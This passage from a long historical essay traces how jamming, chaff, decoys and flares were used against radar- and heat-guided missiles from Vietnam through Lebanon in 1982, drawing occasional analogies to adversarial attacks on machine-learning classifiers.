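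The North Vietnamese responded with passive tracking, in which crews followed the jamming signal itself. The noise hid the target's range, so crews found it by comparing bearings from widely separated radars, linked by radio or telephone, or by transmitting briefly. A highly skilled operator did not need the tracking beam until the missile had left its launcher. Passive tracking was less accurate than normal tracking, but it gave the pilot little warning and Shrike almost nothing to home on.

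In November 1967, missiles shot down eight aircraft in four days even though the aircraft carried jamming pods. Investigators found two causes. Some Fan Songs had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band that the pods were jamming. Some aircraft had also flown closer together to tighten their bomb pattern when a ground radar was directing the release, which made them easy to track passively. Orders went out at once to widen the formations and shift the centre frequency of the jamming. The fix was quick because crews only had to change their spacing and a frequency. If an opponent finds a way past a neural network, there may be no single setting to correct.

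Pilots had no doubt that the pods saved them. In the same region, the Air Force's loss rate was four times as high without pods as with them. Nalty calls this comparison far from conclusive, because the targets, the weather, the number of aircraft and the experience of both sides had also changed. The Weasels were learning to suppress radars in the same months, so they may have caused some of the improvement.

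Deception jamming did not suit every aircraft. The Air Force gave some lone reconnaissance jets a deception jammer, which sent false echoes to enemy radar. Gunners fired so heavily at the false targets that damage to the real aircraft seemed inevitable, so commanders switched to noise-jamming pods.

### 5. Jamming the missile's beacon, and guiding it by eye

In December 1967 American pods began to jam the missile's beacon as well as the radar's view of the aircraft. The radar then picked up a distorted position for the missile, and the computer sent the missile the wrong steering commands. Over the next four months batteries fired nearly 500 missiles at radar-hunting F-105s and shot down three, two of which had been jamming the tracking beam instead of the beacon.

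Missile crews using the optical sight introduced in 1968 still needed their missile's beacon to track it, and American fighter crews in 1972 considered jamming the beacon the only electronic countermeasure that worked against these missile crews. By that December, the defenders seemed to have fitted some missiles with a more powerful beacon that was harder to jam. Khyupenen wrote that jamming from fighters did not disrupt the missiles' guidance at all, because the guidance was well protected. He was describing the last weeks of the campaign, so he may have been referring to missiles with the improved beacon.

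There had been a long lull between the two. President Johnson stopped the regular bombing of the North in November 1968, and for more than three years American aircraft flew mostly around its edges, where there were fewer missiles. Some Weasels stopped carrying their jammers. Robert Belli, a Weasel pilot, was flying without one when a missile shot him down in December 1971. He spoke of "lessons learned and forgotten", and blamed the rapid turnover of crews and the light threat.

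When heavy bombing resumed in the spring of 1972, American aircraft again carried jamming pods and flew in the old formation. Enemy fighters exploited the formation's poor rear view and shot down 15 American aircraft in May and June. The fighter wings then spread the formation out and had the aircraft weave continually so that pilots could look behind them. The weaving also turned out to disrupt the Fan Song radar's measurements of range and angle.

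The Americans also used far more chaff than before. F-4s flew ahead of the bombers and laid chaff corridors more than 50 kilometres long. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that 22.5 per cent of the missiles that missed aircraft outside the corridors came within about 60 metres, compared with only 6.5 per cent inside. But a corridor also showed the defenders which way the bombers were coming, and it didn't protect the aircraft laying it.

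### 6. Linebacker II, and the cost of repeating a tactic

In Operation Linebacker II, from 18 to 29 December 1972, B-52 heavy bombers attacked the areas around Hanoi and Haiphong at night. They flew in cells of three and combined their jamming. For the first three nights, the cells followed one another along the same route at similar heights, then made a steep turn of 113 to 160 degrees after dropping their bombs. Missiles destroyed three bombers on the first night, none on the second and six on the third.

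The turn caused much of the trouble. It pointed the jamming away from the missile sites and, on the first night, took the bombers into a headwind of at least 71 knots. The officers who approved it knew that it weakened the jamming but thought a quick exit mattered more. Drenkowski and Grau trace it to nuclear bombing, in which a crew had to turn hard to escape the blast. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in the war, believes it was simply a leftover procedure that nobody dared to change. Both explanations may be true, if the officers were defending a manoeuvre they had inherited.

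The planners had already seen a B-52 lost this way. On 22 November, a missile crew near Vinh tracked the bomber all the way to its target by its jamming alone. As it banked away, the crew switched on their Fan Song radar just long enough to fix its position, then fired the two missiles that destroyed it. But an April raid on Haiphong had used the same basic procedures without loss, and when the second night of Linebacker II also passed without loss, the planners saw no need for drastic change.

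Khyupenen wrote that the bomber crews helped the defenders prepare by turning on their jamming too early. Missile batteries could detect it from 180 to 200 kilometres away and begin working out their firing data. Their most successful method was to use the Fan Song radar for five to seven seconds before launch, fire with it off, and switch it on again 15 to 18 seconds before the missile reached the bomber.

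The Americans began changing their methods on 21 December. That night's plan had 24 of the 30 bombers fly straight on over the sea instead of turning sharply, and each crew moved one jammer from Fan Song's tracking beam to the missile's beacon. B-52s with an older, weaker jammer went to less dangerous targets for the rest of the operation. Wind had also been opening gaps in the chaff. On the 20th, chaff was supposed to protect 27 cells near the missile sites, but only four were in it when they released their bombs and turned. From the 24th, the F-4s laid chaff in broad blankets instead of corridors.

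On 26 December, 120 bombers were due to attack ten targets within 15 minutes. They came from several directions at different heights and made shallower turns. Missiles brought down two bombers, both from three-aircraft cells that were short of jamming because one aircraft had turned back.

After the third night the Air Force lost six more B-52s in eight nights of bombing. The new tactics probably helped, but the bombers also stayed away from Hanoi from the 22nd to the 24th, and the defenders were running out of missiles. Khyupenen claimed that his side was improving and shot down six B-52s on the 26th. American records do not support that figure, although Drenkowski and Grau suspect that the official American total of 15 for the whole operation is too low. The evidence that chaff helped is stronger, since no B-52 was damaged inside a dense cloud of it, though the bombers were also jamming.

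### Finding out what worked

In the summer of 1966 the Department of Defense asked the Air Force how well its countermeasures were working, and headquarters had trouble finding reliable data. The chief of staff gave the problem to the Air Force Security Service, which set up a small group in Texas. From March 1967 the group sent out short reports immediately after each day's strikes, reconstructed selected missions by computer, and looked for longer-term trends. In its own review after the war, the Air Force considered this continuing analysis a key reason its equipment and techniques had improved.

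For this work, the group needed more than Air Force sources. It also relied on National Security Agency intercepts of North Vietnamese radar and radio signals, which showed how the defenders had reacted to each countermeasure. Secrecy then limited the use of the results, because field commanders received the conclusions without the supporting evidence.

An army hiding its vehicles from a camera and a neural network might have no enemy signals to intercept, and would then have to judge its camouflage by where the enemy's weapons fell.

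Even with good intercepts, the analysis could arrive late. The group found that all three bombers lost on the first night of Linebacker II were in the post-target turn, and that nobody in their cells was jamming the beacon. Its report was available on 23 December, after missiles had destroyed 11 B-52s. The planners had already changed the jamming and most of the turns on 21 December, without waiting for the report.

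## Israel and the SA-6: surprised in 1973, victorious in 1982

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli aircraft carried countermeasures that the Americans had developed in the air war over North Vietnam. David Ivry, who was second-in-command of the Israeli air force in 1973 and its commander from 1977, writes in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982* that Israel acquired them around the time of the War of Attrition with Egypt, from 1968 to 1970. The countermeasures were effective against the missiles they were designed for. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), the SA-2 and the SA-3, a Soviet missile for lower altitudes, seemed to pose only a small threat because Israel had spent years working on jamming them. But Israel had no electronic countermeasures against two newer missiles, the SA-6 and the shoulder-fired SA-7.

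### Why the old jamming failed against the SA-6

An SA-6 battery had four tracked launchers, each with three missiles, and a tracked vehicle that carried the radars. These radars worked on different frequencies from Fan Song, the SA-2's tracking radar. A jamming pod set for Fan Song, however powerful, therefore had no effect on the SA-6's radars, just as American jamming in 1972 had missed radars on an unexpected band.

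Even on the right frequency, some of the usual techniques would have failed because the SA-6 was guided differently from the SA-2. The SA-2 followed radio commands from the ground. In an SA-6 battery, the radar tracked the aircraft while a second transmitter illuminated it with a continuous radio wave, and a seeker in the missile's nose homed on the reflection. Range-gate pull-off could not mislead the seeker because a continuous wave has no pulses to delay. Drifting chaff had little effect because the seeker identified its target by the reflection's Doppler shift. Jamming the missile's beacon, which had worked well against the SA-2, could not stop the seeker from following the aircraft. Velocity-gate pull-off might have worked, but Israel had no jammer that could use it against the SA-6.

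The battery was also hard to find. An SA-6 unit could pack up and leave in about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for an SA-2 unit, so a photograph of its site could quickly go out of date. Before the war, Egypt moved its SA-6s from airfields 45 nautical miles (83 kilometres) west of the Suez Canal to positions less than five miles from it.

### A known missile and an untested plan

The SA-6 had never been used in combat before October 1973, but Israel knew about it. Egypt and Syria had received 25 battalions of SA-6s in 1972 and 1973. Bolia's *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* argues that the missile defences as a whole did not surprise Israeli pilots, who had already fought through earlier versions and worked out how to attack them. It argues that Israel's mistake was to count on having enough warning. Military intelligence had guaranteed at least 48 hours' notice of an Arab attack,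 and the air force had planned to use that time for a pre-emptive strike on the missile sites.

The warning never came before both Arab armies attacked on the afternoon of 6 October. The Israeli army needed air support at once, so the air force went straight into the missile defences to bomb tanks and bridges. Ivry says that the plan for attacking the missiles was therefore never tested. Bolia may judge the plan too favourably, though. By Ivry's account, Israel had failed before the war to develop a weapon for destroying missile sites, and even with two days' notice its pilots would have had no jammer for the SA-6.

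A learned system could fail in both of these ways. Its training data may contain no examples of a new enemy weapon, and its users may rely on a plan that only works if the system performs from the first hour. Collecting more data would help with the first problem, but the second is a planning problem.

### What shot the aircraft down

The CIA counts 51 Israeli aircraft lost on each front. Israel flew about 8,400 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against Egypt and a third as many against Syria, so it lost 0.61 aircraft per 100 sorties on the Egyptian front and 1.8 on the Syrian. These rates are approximate because the analysts knew only how Israel had divided its ground-attack sorties between the fronts and assumed the same split for its air-defence sorties.

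The Israeli air force had less choice about where to fly on the Syrian front than over the Suez Canal. Syrian tanks were close to Israeli towns, so it had to fly into the most heavily defended part of the front, whatever the losses. It lost 43 aircraft there in the first eight days, including 21 A-4 attack aircraft and 14 F-4s. Egypt had far more missiles and guns than Syria, with some 130 missile battalions to Syria's 37. Both countries used the same types, and the CIA found no significant difference in training.

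The CIA also sorts Israeli losses on both fronts by cause:

| Cause | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missiles | 40 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 31 |
| Missiles or guns, uncertain which | 6 |
| SA-7 shoulder-fired missiles | 4 |
| Air combat | 3 |
| Technical failure, other and unknown | 25 |
| Total | 109 |

These figures do not separate the SA-6 from the older missiles. If the SA-2 and SA-3 were as easy to counter as the CIA believed, the SA-6 probably caused most of the 40 losses. Even all 40 would be just over a third of the total. (The table attributes only 81 losses to ground weapons on both fronts combined, but a passage in the same study credits each Arab air defence system with 51.) The effects of missiles and guns cannot be fully separated either, because pilots who dived to avoid missiles came within range of the guns, as in Vietnam.

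Reports of Israel's early aircraft losses vary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) gives 50 aircraft lost in about 1,220 sorties over the first three days, or 4 per cent. The CIA counts 32 lost in 1,897 sorties over the first four days on the Egyptian front alone, or 1.7 per cent. The magazine's sortie count may include only some types of mission. By the CIA's figures, losses on even the worst day over Egypt were lighter than on the first day of the 1967 war, when Arab air defences were rudimentary.

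### A mixture of defences

The CIA emphasised the variety of the Arab defences. Along the canal, Egypt had about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 firing units, with more than 2,000 guns among them. The SA-2 could reach above 18,000 metres and the other weapons covered the heights below, so no altitude was safe. The radars also used so many frequency bands that no fighter could carry enough jammers to counter them all. The F-4 could carry more jamming equipment than the A-4, which was one reason Israel used it to attack missile sites. Israel still lost F-4s at more than twice their average rate for the Egyptian front during the six days of major raids into the defended zone.

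Armies could also mix learned systems, for example by having several classifiers check the same image. This might give less protection than it seems to, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, especially models trained on similar images, whereas a jammer tuned to an SA-2 does nothing to an SA-6. Pairing a camera with a radar would be closer to Egypt's mix of air defenses, because an attacker would have to fool two different kinds of sensor.

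### How Israel recovered during the war

Until 9 October, the air force concentrated on the Egyptian bridges over the canal, where Egypt had placed its heaviest defences. It abandoned that effort the next day, and its loss rate on that front fell to 0.29 per cent for the rest of the war. Pilots found they could cope if they stayed above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres). At that height they were out of effective range of the guns, their jamming worked well enough against the SA-2 and SA-3, and they had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to dodge the missile.

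Israeli losses fell, but attacks became less accurate. Pilots almost entirely stopped strafing and dropping napalm, which would have been very effective against the crowded Egyptian bridgeheads but required long, low approaches. Much of the fall in losses came from no longer attempting the most dangerous attacks.

American help arrived too late to explain the improvement over Egypt. The United States sent replacement aircraft and electronic countermeasures, but its main airlift did not reach Israel until 14 October, four days after the change in tactics.

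On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops crossed the canal and began to overrun missile sites on the far bank. With many of the sites gone, Israeli air activity peaked between 18 and 22 October. Small ground units pinned down Egyptian troops and called in aircraft to bomb them, which would have been far too dangerous a week earlier. The defences still posed some threat, and Israel lost six aircraft in 263 strike sorties on 18 October, but it lost none in 357 the next day. On the Syrian front, where ground troops made no such breakthrough, the air force never broke down the missile defences.

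The CIA saw no sign that electronic warfare had a major impact on the 1973 war, although Israel used it heavily to limit its losses. The analysts admitted that their reporting on the subject was very sketchy. They also assessed only the electronic warfare that took place, and a jammer that worked against the SA-6 in the first four days might have mattered a good deal. The Arab air defences worked mainly by keeping Israeli aircraft away. The Egyptian bridges stayed in use, and convoys crowded together on the roads to them often escaped attack.

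### Nine years of preparation

The war lasted less than three weeks, and Israel took nine years to develop its full answer to the missiles. In January 1974 the air force commander approved a document on the lessons of the war. Ivry stresses that it called for a "system" for attacking missiles rather than a specific weapon. The system would include intelligence, communications, command and training as well as munitions. (The Israeli navy had already prepared in this way for the missile boats it met in 1973, and lost none of its own.)

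In April 1981 Syria moved SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon, after Israel shot down two Syrian helicopters. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary 1988), a study by an American air force officer, identifies two mistakes Syria then made. Its crews dug in their mobile SA-6s and left them in place for over a year, although Soviet doctrine called for regular moves and dummy sites. They also switched on their radars often, and used more of them than they needed in training.

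Israel watched the missile batteries with small unmanned aircraft. The Mastiff carried a television camera and a panoramic still camera, and the Scout recorded radar signals. Together they gave the Israelis the batteries' locations and exact radar frequencies. Aircrews practised for months against dummy sites in the Negev desert. Israel also held repeated exercises on its northern border. The Syrians and the Palestinian forces in Lebanon reacted to the first five and then stopped responding, and Israel invaded on the ninth occasion.

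An attacker can study a learned system in a similar way, by giving it inputs and watching how it responds. Even if the system transmits nothing, the attacker can learn from what its guns shoot at, as in the Gobi exercise. A defender could hold fire to reveal less, at the risk of letting a real target through.

### The attack of 9 June 1982

Israeli troops entered Lebanon on 6 June, and commanders on the ground soon wanted the missiles removed. Ivry recommended waiting until 9 June because he had learned that Syria was about to rearrange its defences. Overnight, Syria brought in more SA-6s from the Golan Heights, and drones found five new batteries beyond the 14 already on the target list. Because the move weakened the defences on the road to Damascus, it also reassured Ivry that Syria did not expect a wider war.

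The attack began at 14:00. Syria ordered its patrolling fighters to land, and within five minutes it had none in the air. Its missile crews could now fire at anything without having to identify it first.

In Clary's reconstruction, Israel then sent in two types of decoy drone, the air-launched Samson and the ground-launched Delilah, which looked like attacking aircraft on radar. They came from the direction of the afternoon sun, which made it harder for the missile crews to use their optical sights. The crews switched on their radars and fired most of their ready missiles at the drones.

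While the crews were reloading, Israel began jamming from a converted Boeing 707, helicopters, the attacking aircraft and the ground. Rockets scattered chaff, and artillery shelled the sites using television pictures from the Mastiffs. Ivry says the air force used twice as much jamming and chaff as its analysts thought necessary. F-4s then fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Other aircraft followed at low level and bombed the surviving radar vans and launchers from several directions. Some Syrian crews fired without radar and missed. Others lit smoke screens too late to hide the sites, and the smoke showed the pilots where to aim.

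After about 20 minutes, Syria sent its fighters back up to protect the missiles. Syrian pilots depended on ground controllers to direct them to their targets, and Israel was jamming their radios. They flew in too low for Syrian radars to track them and kept using the same route, so Israeli fighters could wait for them. According to Ivry, Israel shot down 26 Syrian aircraft in 40 minutes and lost none.

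Ivry stopped the attack when an officer told him that 13 batteries were destroyed, each with two confirmations, and that the other six were paralysed, with one confirmation each. A silent battery might have been wrecked, or its crew might only have switched off the radar, which may explain some of the disagreement about the result. Clary says that Israel destroyed 17 of 19 batteries, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 19. Some accounts give 29 of 30, which must include batteries that were not on Ivry's list.

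The accounts also differ about which equipment mattered. Clary gives a central role to the E-2C, an American-built radar aircraft that served as an airborne command post. Ivry writes that Israel deliberately publicised the E-2C as a cover story for other activity in the air, and that the aircraft, designed for use over the sea, had many difficulties over land. Clary had only open sources, so his version may repeat some Israeli deception. Ivry was better placed to know what happened, but he also commanded the operation and had spent years building the system he credits for its success.

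### A better countermeasure or a better-run air force?

Israel may have defeated the SA-6 in 1982 simply because it had the countermeasure it lacked in 1973. It had since measured the radars' frequencies and could now jam them. The Syrians seem to have taken a similar view. The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) reports that they blamed the defeat on their Soviet weapons, not on how they had operated them.

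The other explanation is that a well-prepared attacker beat a static and badly run defence. *On Target* (Stephens, 2018) treats the battle as the prototype of networked warfare, in which commanders pass information immediately to whoever needs it. Most of the Israeli methods relied on Syrian habits. The bombers needed batteries that stayed where the drones had found them, the anti-radiation missiles needed radars that transmitted, and the decoys needed crews who would fire at them. The Syrian defences, like those of 1973, were a mixture of SA-2s, SA-3s and SA-6s, but Israel had had more than a year to study them.

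Comparing the two wars cannot settle the question, because by 1982 Israel had changed its equipment and organisation and could also choose when to attack. A smaller episode two weeks later is more informative. Syria moved new batteries into Lebanon, and a missile fired from Syria shot down an F-4 in an ambush. The new batteries kept moving and hid in villages. Israeli drones tracked them until they came out, and Ivry believes the air force caught three of the four. Moving made the batteries more dangerous and harder to attack, as the second explanation would predict. But it did not save most of them from an air force that could track them continuously, though tracking four batteries is easier than tracking 19.

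The second explanation fits the evidence better, although good organisation would have achieved much less without working jammers. Clary reports that the Israelis themselves warned against drawing general lessons. The operation was limited, they knew where the missiles were, and they had the initiative and superior numbers throughout.

### What changed afterwards

Israel's success also gave its opponents a chance to study its methods. When Ivry briefed former air force commanders on the evening of the attack, one of them objected that Israel had exposed weapons in a limited operation that it might need in a major war. Ivry had worried about this himself. He argues that the deterrent effect justified revealing the weapons, since Israel did not have to fight a major war between 1982 and 2010, but he attributes that only partly to the battle.

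The Soviet Union replaced all the aircraft Syria had lost and supplied new radars, at least two squadrons of newer fighters and an automated system to link Syria's air defences. It also sent two units of the long-range SA-5 missile with Soviet crews. The Heritage Foundation's *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends* warned that the SA-5s threatened Israeli air superiority. The CIA considered them of marginal value to the Syrian forces and mainly a sign of Moscow's commitment. It saw few signs that Syria had adopted new tactics, and expected Israel's military lead to grow over the next five years.

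Syria also looked for ways to avoid the contest in the air. Ivry recalls that its defence minister concluded the next war would be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and Syria began buying Scuds.

Other air forces could not count on the same result. The newsletter Trench Art describes the first US air strike on Syrian forces in Lebanon, in December 1983, as a disaster. Israel did not gain lasting political control from its victory. By the spring of 1984, according to the CIA, Syria had recovered from its military defeat and strengthened its political position in Lebanon.

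## Heat-seeking missiles and flares: telling a target from a decoy

The Syrian crews of 1982 fired at drones that looked like aircraft on their radars. A heat-seeking missile has to tell targets from decoys after launch, within seconds and without an operator. It is an early machine classifier because it sorts the hot objects in view into targets and everything else, though engineers wrote the rules for Cold War missiles by hand. It also transmits nothing, and White (2012), in the US Navy teaching text *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, points out that an aircraft may have no warning until the missile's motor lights.

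### How a spinning disc steers a missile

Most early missiles used a simple seeker. A small telescope in the nose focuses infrared radiation onto a single detector, and a disc called a reticle spins in front of it, about 100 times a second in White's example. Half the disc has alternating clear and opaque spokes. The other half is a uniform grey that lets through half the radiation. The seeker turns a hot spot into a steering signal as follows:

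1. While the image of a hot engine falls on the spokes, they chop it up and the detector's signal flickers 1,000 times a second. While the image falls on the grey half, the signal is steady. Each turn of the disc therefore produces one burst of flicker.
2. The timing of the burst gives the engine's direction. If the engine is to the upper left, the burst comes as the spokes pass the upper left.
3. The seeker swings the telescope that way until the image reaches the centre of the disc, where the spokes no longer chop it and the flicker stops.
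4. The missile steers by how fast the telescope has to turn. A constant bearing means a collision course, as it does for two ships at sea. If the bearing drifts, the missile's fins turn it until the drift stops.

The spokes also reject some false targets. Each spoke is about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft, whereas a sunlit cloud covers several at once and produces only a weak flicker. A flare is small enough to pass this test.

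### Why a brighter flare captures the seeker

The US Navy was studying heat decoys before it had a heat-seeking missile in service. *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles* (Saunders, Smith and Fox, 1950) proposed protecting ships with showers of burning carbon granules that would offer the missile "a more attractive target". The standard aircraft flare also relies on hot carbon. It burns magnesium with Teflon and a synthetic rubber, which produces a stream of glowing carbon particles. A common Navy cartridge is under 15 centimetres long and 4 wide, so the flare has to burn very hot to outshine a jet engine.

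When an aircraft and a flare are both in view, a simple seeker points at the average of their positions, weighted by brightness:

p = (Ia·a + If·f) / (Ia + If)

Here a and f are the directions of the aircraft and the flare, and Ia and If are their brightnesses at the wavelengths the detector picks up. If the flare is four times as bright as the aircraft, the seeker points four-fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the aircraft slides towards the edge of the seeker's view.

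The first model of the Sidewinder, an American missile of the 1950s, had a field of view 4 degrees across, according to Air Power Australia's *The Sidewinder Story*. By this formula the aircraft would leave that view once it was 2.5 degrees from the flare, or 44 metres at a range of one kilometre. In practice the flare draws the missile away a little sooner, because the seeker responds more weakly towards the edge of its view. Most infrared missiles cannot search for a lost target in flight, so the aircraft is then safe.

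The flare has to reach full brightness while it is still close to the aircraft and keep burning until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view. It must also separate slowly enough for the seeker to follow it. Missile designers found ways to exploit several of these requirements to counter flares.

### Rules for rejecting flares

Unlike an aircraft in steady flight, a flare brightens almost instantly, so a seeker can treat a sudden jump in brightness as a sign of a decoy. White considers this clue too weak to use alone, but a missile can use it to trigger other checks. A flare that brightens slowly may avoid triggering them. Such a flare works better at long range, because at short range it may fall out of the seeker's view before it is bright enough.

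Colour is a stronger clue, because hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at shorter wavelengths. *L-166 Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures* (Koch, 2010), a NATO summary, gives the average temperature of an aircraft as about 700 kelvin and that of an ordinary flare as about 2,000. A two-colour seeker measures brightness in a short band, A (1.8 to 2.5 micrometres), and a longer one, B (3.5 to 4.8). The ratio B/A is 7 to 10 for an aircraft and about 0.3 for the flare. The standard formula for thermal radiation gives similar ratios for ideal emitters at the two temperatures, about 6.7 and 0.4.

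Flare makers responded with spectrally matched flares, whose ratio is closer to an aircraft's. Their fuels burn with as little soot as possible and produce hot carbon dioxide, which radiates strongly in band B. But airflow weakens them. Koch (2008), in *Pyrotechnic Countermeasures*, estimates that at 250 knots a carbon-based flare of this kind loses nine-tenths of its output and its ratio falls to 66 per cent of the value at rest. Citing a patent, he takes a ratio of 2 in flight as enough to fool a two-colour seeker, so the flare needs a ratio of at least 3 at rest. It must also emit at least 35 joules per gram per steradian (a unit of solid angle) in band B to imitate one jet engine.

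Koch tested four mixtures at rest:

| Main fuel | Output in band B (needs 35) | Ratio B/A (needs 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,4-dicyanobenzene | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| 3,5-dinitrobenzonitrile | 33.1 | 5.3 |
| E-stilbene | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| 9,10-dihydroanthracene | 41.1 | 2.9 |

Only the first and third fuels meet both requirements. The brightest mixture fails on colour because it makes the most soot. The two successful results are provisional, since the patent's figure is for Mach 0.83, about twice the speed at which Koch estimated the losses. However, matched flares did reach the market. Elbit Systems' *Advanced spectral flares against heat-seeking missiles* advertises some that fit the same dispensers as two standard American flares, so an air force could adopt them without modifying its aircraft.

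A seeker can also tell a flare from an aircraft by its motion. An ordinary flare has no engine, so the air slows it sharply and it drops behind and below the aircraft. Richardson, Tranquillino-Minerva and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling the improved protection of fast jets from the IR MANPADS threat*, simulated a missile that compares the two paths, a technique known as relative kinematics. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* lists a simpler version, which uses the flare's position above or below the target. Aircraft can make position a less reliable cue by ejecting flares in several directions. A flare with its own thrust can keep up with the aircraft for longer, and Koch cites a 1998 American patent on mixtures for such flares. But the motor and the decoy material have to share a small cartridge.

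Narrowing the seeker's field of view strengthens the motion test, because a decelerating flare drops out of a narrow view sooner. The Sidewinder's view shrank from 4 degrees to 2.5 in a later naval model. But this only helps if the seeker stays on the aircraft. If the flare draws the seeker away, the aircraft also leaves a narrow view sooner. In the earlier example, this would happen at a separation of 27 metres instead of 44. A crew can also release flares in quick succession, so that another comes into view as each one leaves.

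Crews rarely know which of these rules an approaching missile uses. When White was writing, no system in service could identify the type of an approaching infrared missile, so he recommended releasing a mixture of decoys, together and in sequence. A combination that fails when the missile is 3 kilometres away may work at 600 metres.

### A rule with two features

Suppose a seeker measures g, how much a source brightens in a tenth of a second, and q, the source's colour ratio. It rejects the source as a decoy if g is greater than 2 and q is less than 2. On a chart with g on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the rejected sources fall in the lower right-hand corner. The values of g below are invented, but those of q follow from the temperatures and tests already described.

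| Source | g | q | Seeker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 700 kelvin | 1.1 | 8 | Target |
| Hot engine parts at 1,000 kelvin | 1.1 | 1.8 | Target |
| Ordinary flare | 10 | 0.3 | Decoy |
| Spectrally matched flare in flight | 10 | 4.2 | Target (wrong) |
| Slow-burning ordinary flare | 1.5 | 0.3 | Target (wrong) |

The matched flare crosses the upper edge of the corner, and the slow one crosses the left edge. Each needs to change only one feature because the rule rejects only objects that show both signs of a decoy.

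The designer could reject a source that shows either sign. A decoy would then have to match the aircraft in both features, but the seeker would also reject the hot engine parts in the second row, which are a realistic target. Pollock's *Countermeasure Systems*, a standard handbook, uses 1,000 kelvin for its example target. Alternatively, the designer could keep the original rule and raise the threshold for q to 5. That would catch this matched flare, but the seeker might then reject a real aircraft whose afterburner had just lit, if its hot metal kept the ratio below 5.

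A trained classifier would set its boundary from labelled examples instead of thresholds chosen by an engineer. It would face the same trade-off, and it could be just as wrong about a flare unlike any in its examples.

### The AIM-9P and the Soviet flares

This happened to a hand-designed seeker in 1987, according to Manclark, an American officer. He served in Constant Peg, a secret US Air Force programme that flew Soviet-made fighters in Nevada so American pilots could practise against them. The National Interest's *Yes, U.S. Air Force Pilots Flew Russian MiG-23 Fighters (They Hated Them)* credits him with more than 300 flights in the MiG-21.

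His recollection seems to have first appeared in a 2012 post by Bill Sweetman on Aviation Week's website. Eric Palmer Blog's *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012) reproduced part of it that August, and a flight-simulator forum thread, Avimimus (2015), contains a longer extract that names Manclark. Manclark recalled that maintenance crews took a flare dispenser from a Soviet jet shot down in Afghanistan and had it working on a MiG-21 in four hours. The squadron then tested Soviet flares against the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder with a seeker designed to reject flares.

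The AIM-9P ignored American flares and homed in on the aircraft, but it followed Soviet flares. Manclark explained that the designers had built the seeker to reject American flares. He said the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the same", and that they differed in burn time, intensity and separation.

This is one participant's memory, published 25 years after the event. He did not say how many trials there were or which rule had failed. Air Power Australia mentions added resistance to countermeasures only for the missile's last version, the P-5, so he may have been describing that version or a forerunner. But his explanation is plausible, because the three differences he named affect how a flare brightens, how long it lasts and how it moves across the seeker's view, all of which a seeker can use to identify a decoy.

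### Fitting a seeker to the wrong flares

A machine learning model overfits when it matches the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. If Manclark was right, the AIM-9P's designers did something similar by hand. They chose rules that separated aircraft from the flares they had, and testing with more American flares would have kept confirming those rules. Specialists might prefer to call this distribution shift, because the flares the missile faced in use differed from those used in development. The designers needed Soviet flares, or at least a much wider variety of their own.

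So failing against an unfamiliar decoy is not a weakness unique to machine learning. The AIM-9P's failure does not establish that networks and hand-written rules are equally fragile, though. Manclark could afterward name three physical differences that might explain it, but networks can also fail on changes too small for people to notice.

Designers of countermeasures have made the same mistake. In the early 1970s, American testers fired 17 Redeye missiles at a target drone carrying an infrared jammer, and all 17 missed. They turned the jammer off for the eighteenth shot, which hit. The test is weaker evidence for the jammer than it looks. White explains that the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in the electronics that only the Redeye had. The Redeye also worked at a shorter wavelength, where jamming is easier. Later missiles with the same type of scan missed less often and by smaller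 distances.

The first Sidewinders also performed worse in a different war than they had at first. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, reports that tests and early combat, including high-altitude fights over the Taiwan Strait in 1958, suggested a kill rate of about 60 per cent. Over North Vietnam, the rate had fallen to between 10 and 15 per cent by late 1968. The seekers often followed heat from the ground, but pilots also fired from bad positions and rough handling damaged missiles, so the new surroundings explain only part of the fall.

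Testing against enemy equipment is the obvious remedy, and the United States had done it before. FTD (1974), a report from the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, compared how standard American flares affected American Falcon missiles and the Soviet Atoll. The Air Force tested the Atoll itself even though it was almost an exact copy of the American Sidewinder.

Flare testers usually can't fire the missile. Georgia Tech describes trials that use real aircraft and flares but mount the seekers in vans. A flare pattern passes if the seeker switches from the aircraft to the decoy. White warns that a seeker in a van does not close in on its target as a missile does, so engineers also rely on simulations, whose reliability depends on how well they are checked against reality. Enemy flares can also change in the meantime. Soviet flare development sped up after the American Stinger missile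 reached Afghanistan in 1986, so even a seeker designed around captured Soviet flares might soon have needed new rules.

### Lasers and imaging seekers

Instead of dropping a decoy, an aircraft can use angle deception, as it would against a scanning radar. An onboard jammer pulses a bright infrared source at each likely spin rate of the seeker's disc in turn. The seeker steers away from the aircraft when the bursts arrive in the opposite half of the disc's rotation from the target's own signal. A weak jammer can be worse than none, because it makes the aircraft easier to detect without breaking the missile's lock.

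Missile designers responded with conical scanning, in which the seeker's view moves in a circle around the target. When the aircraft is far enough off-centre, the detector loses sight of it for part of each circle, which is when the jammer needs to inject its signal. Light from a very strong source can still reach the detector by scattering off the optics. Lasers can be that strong because they concentrate their power in a narrow beam, and they worked well in laboratory tests in the mid-1970s. But the aircraft also needs a reliable warning of the launch and a mount that keeps the beam on the missile's nose. White expected missile designers to harden seekers against laser pulses and make missiles home on the laser.

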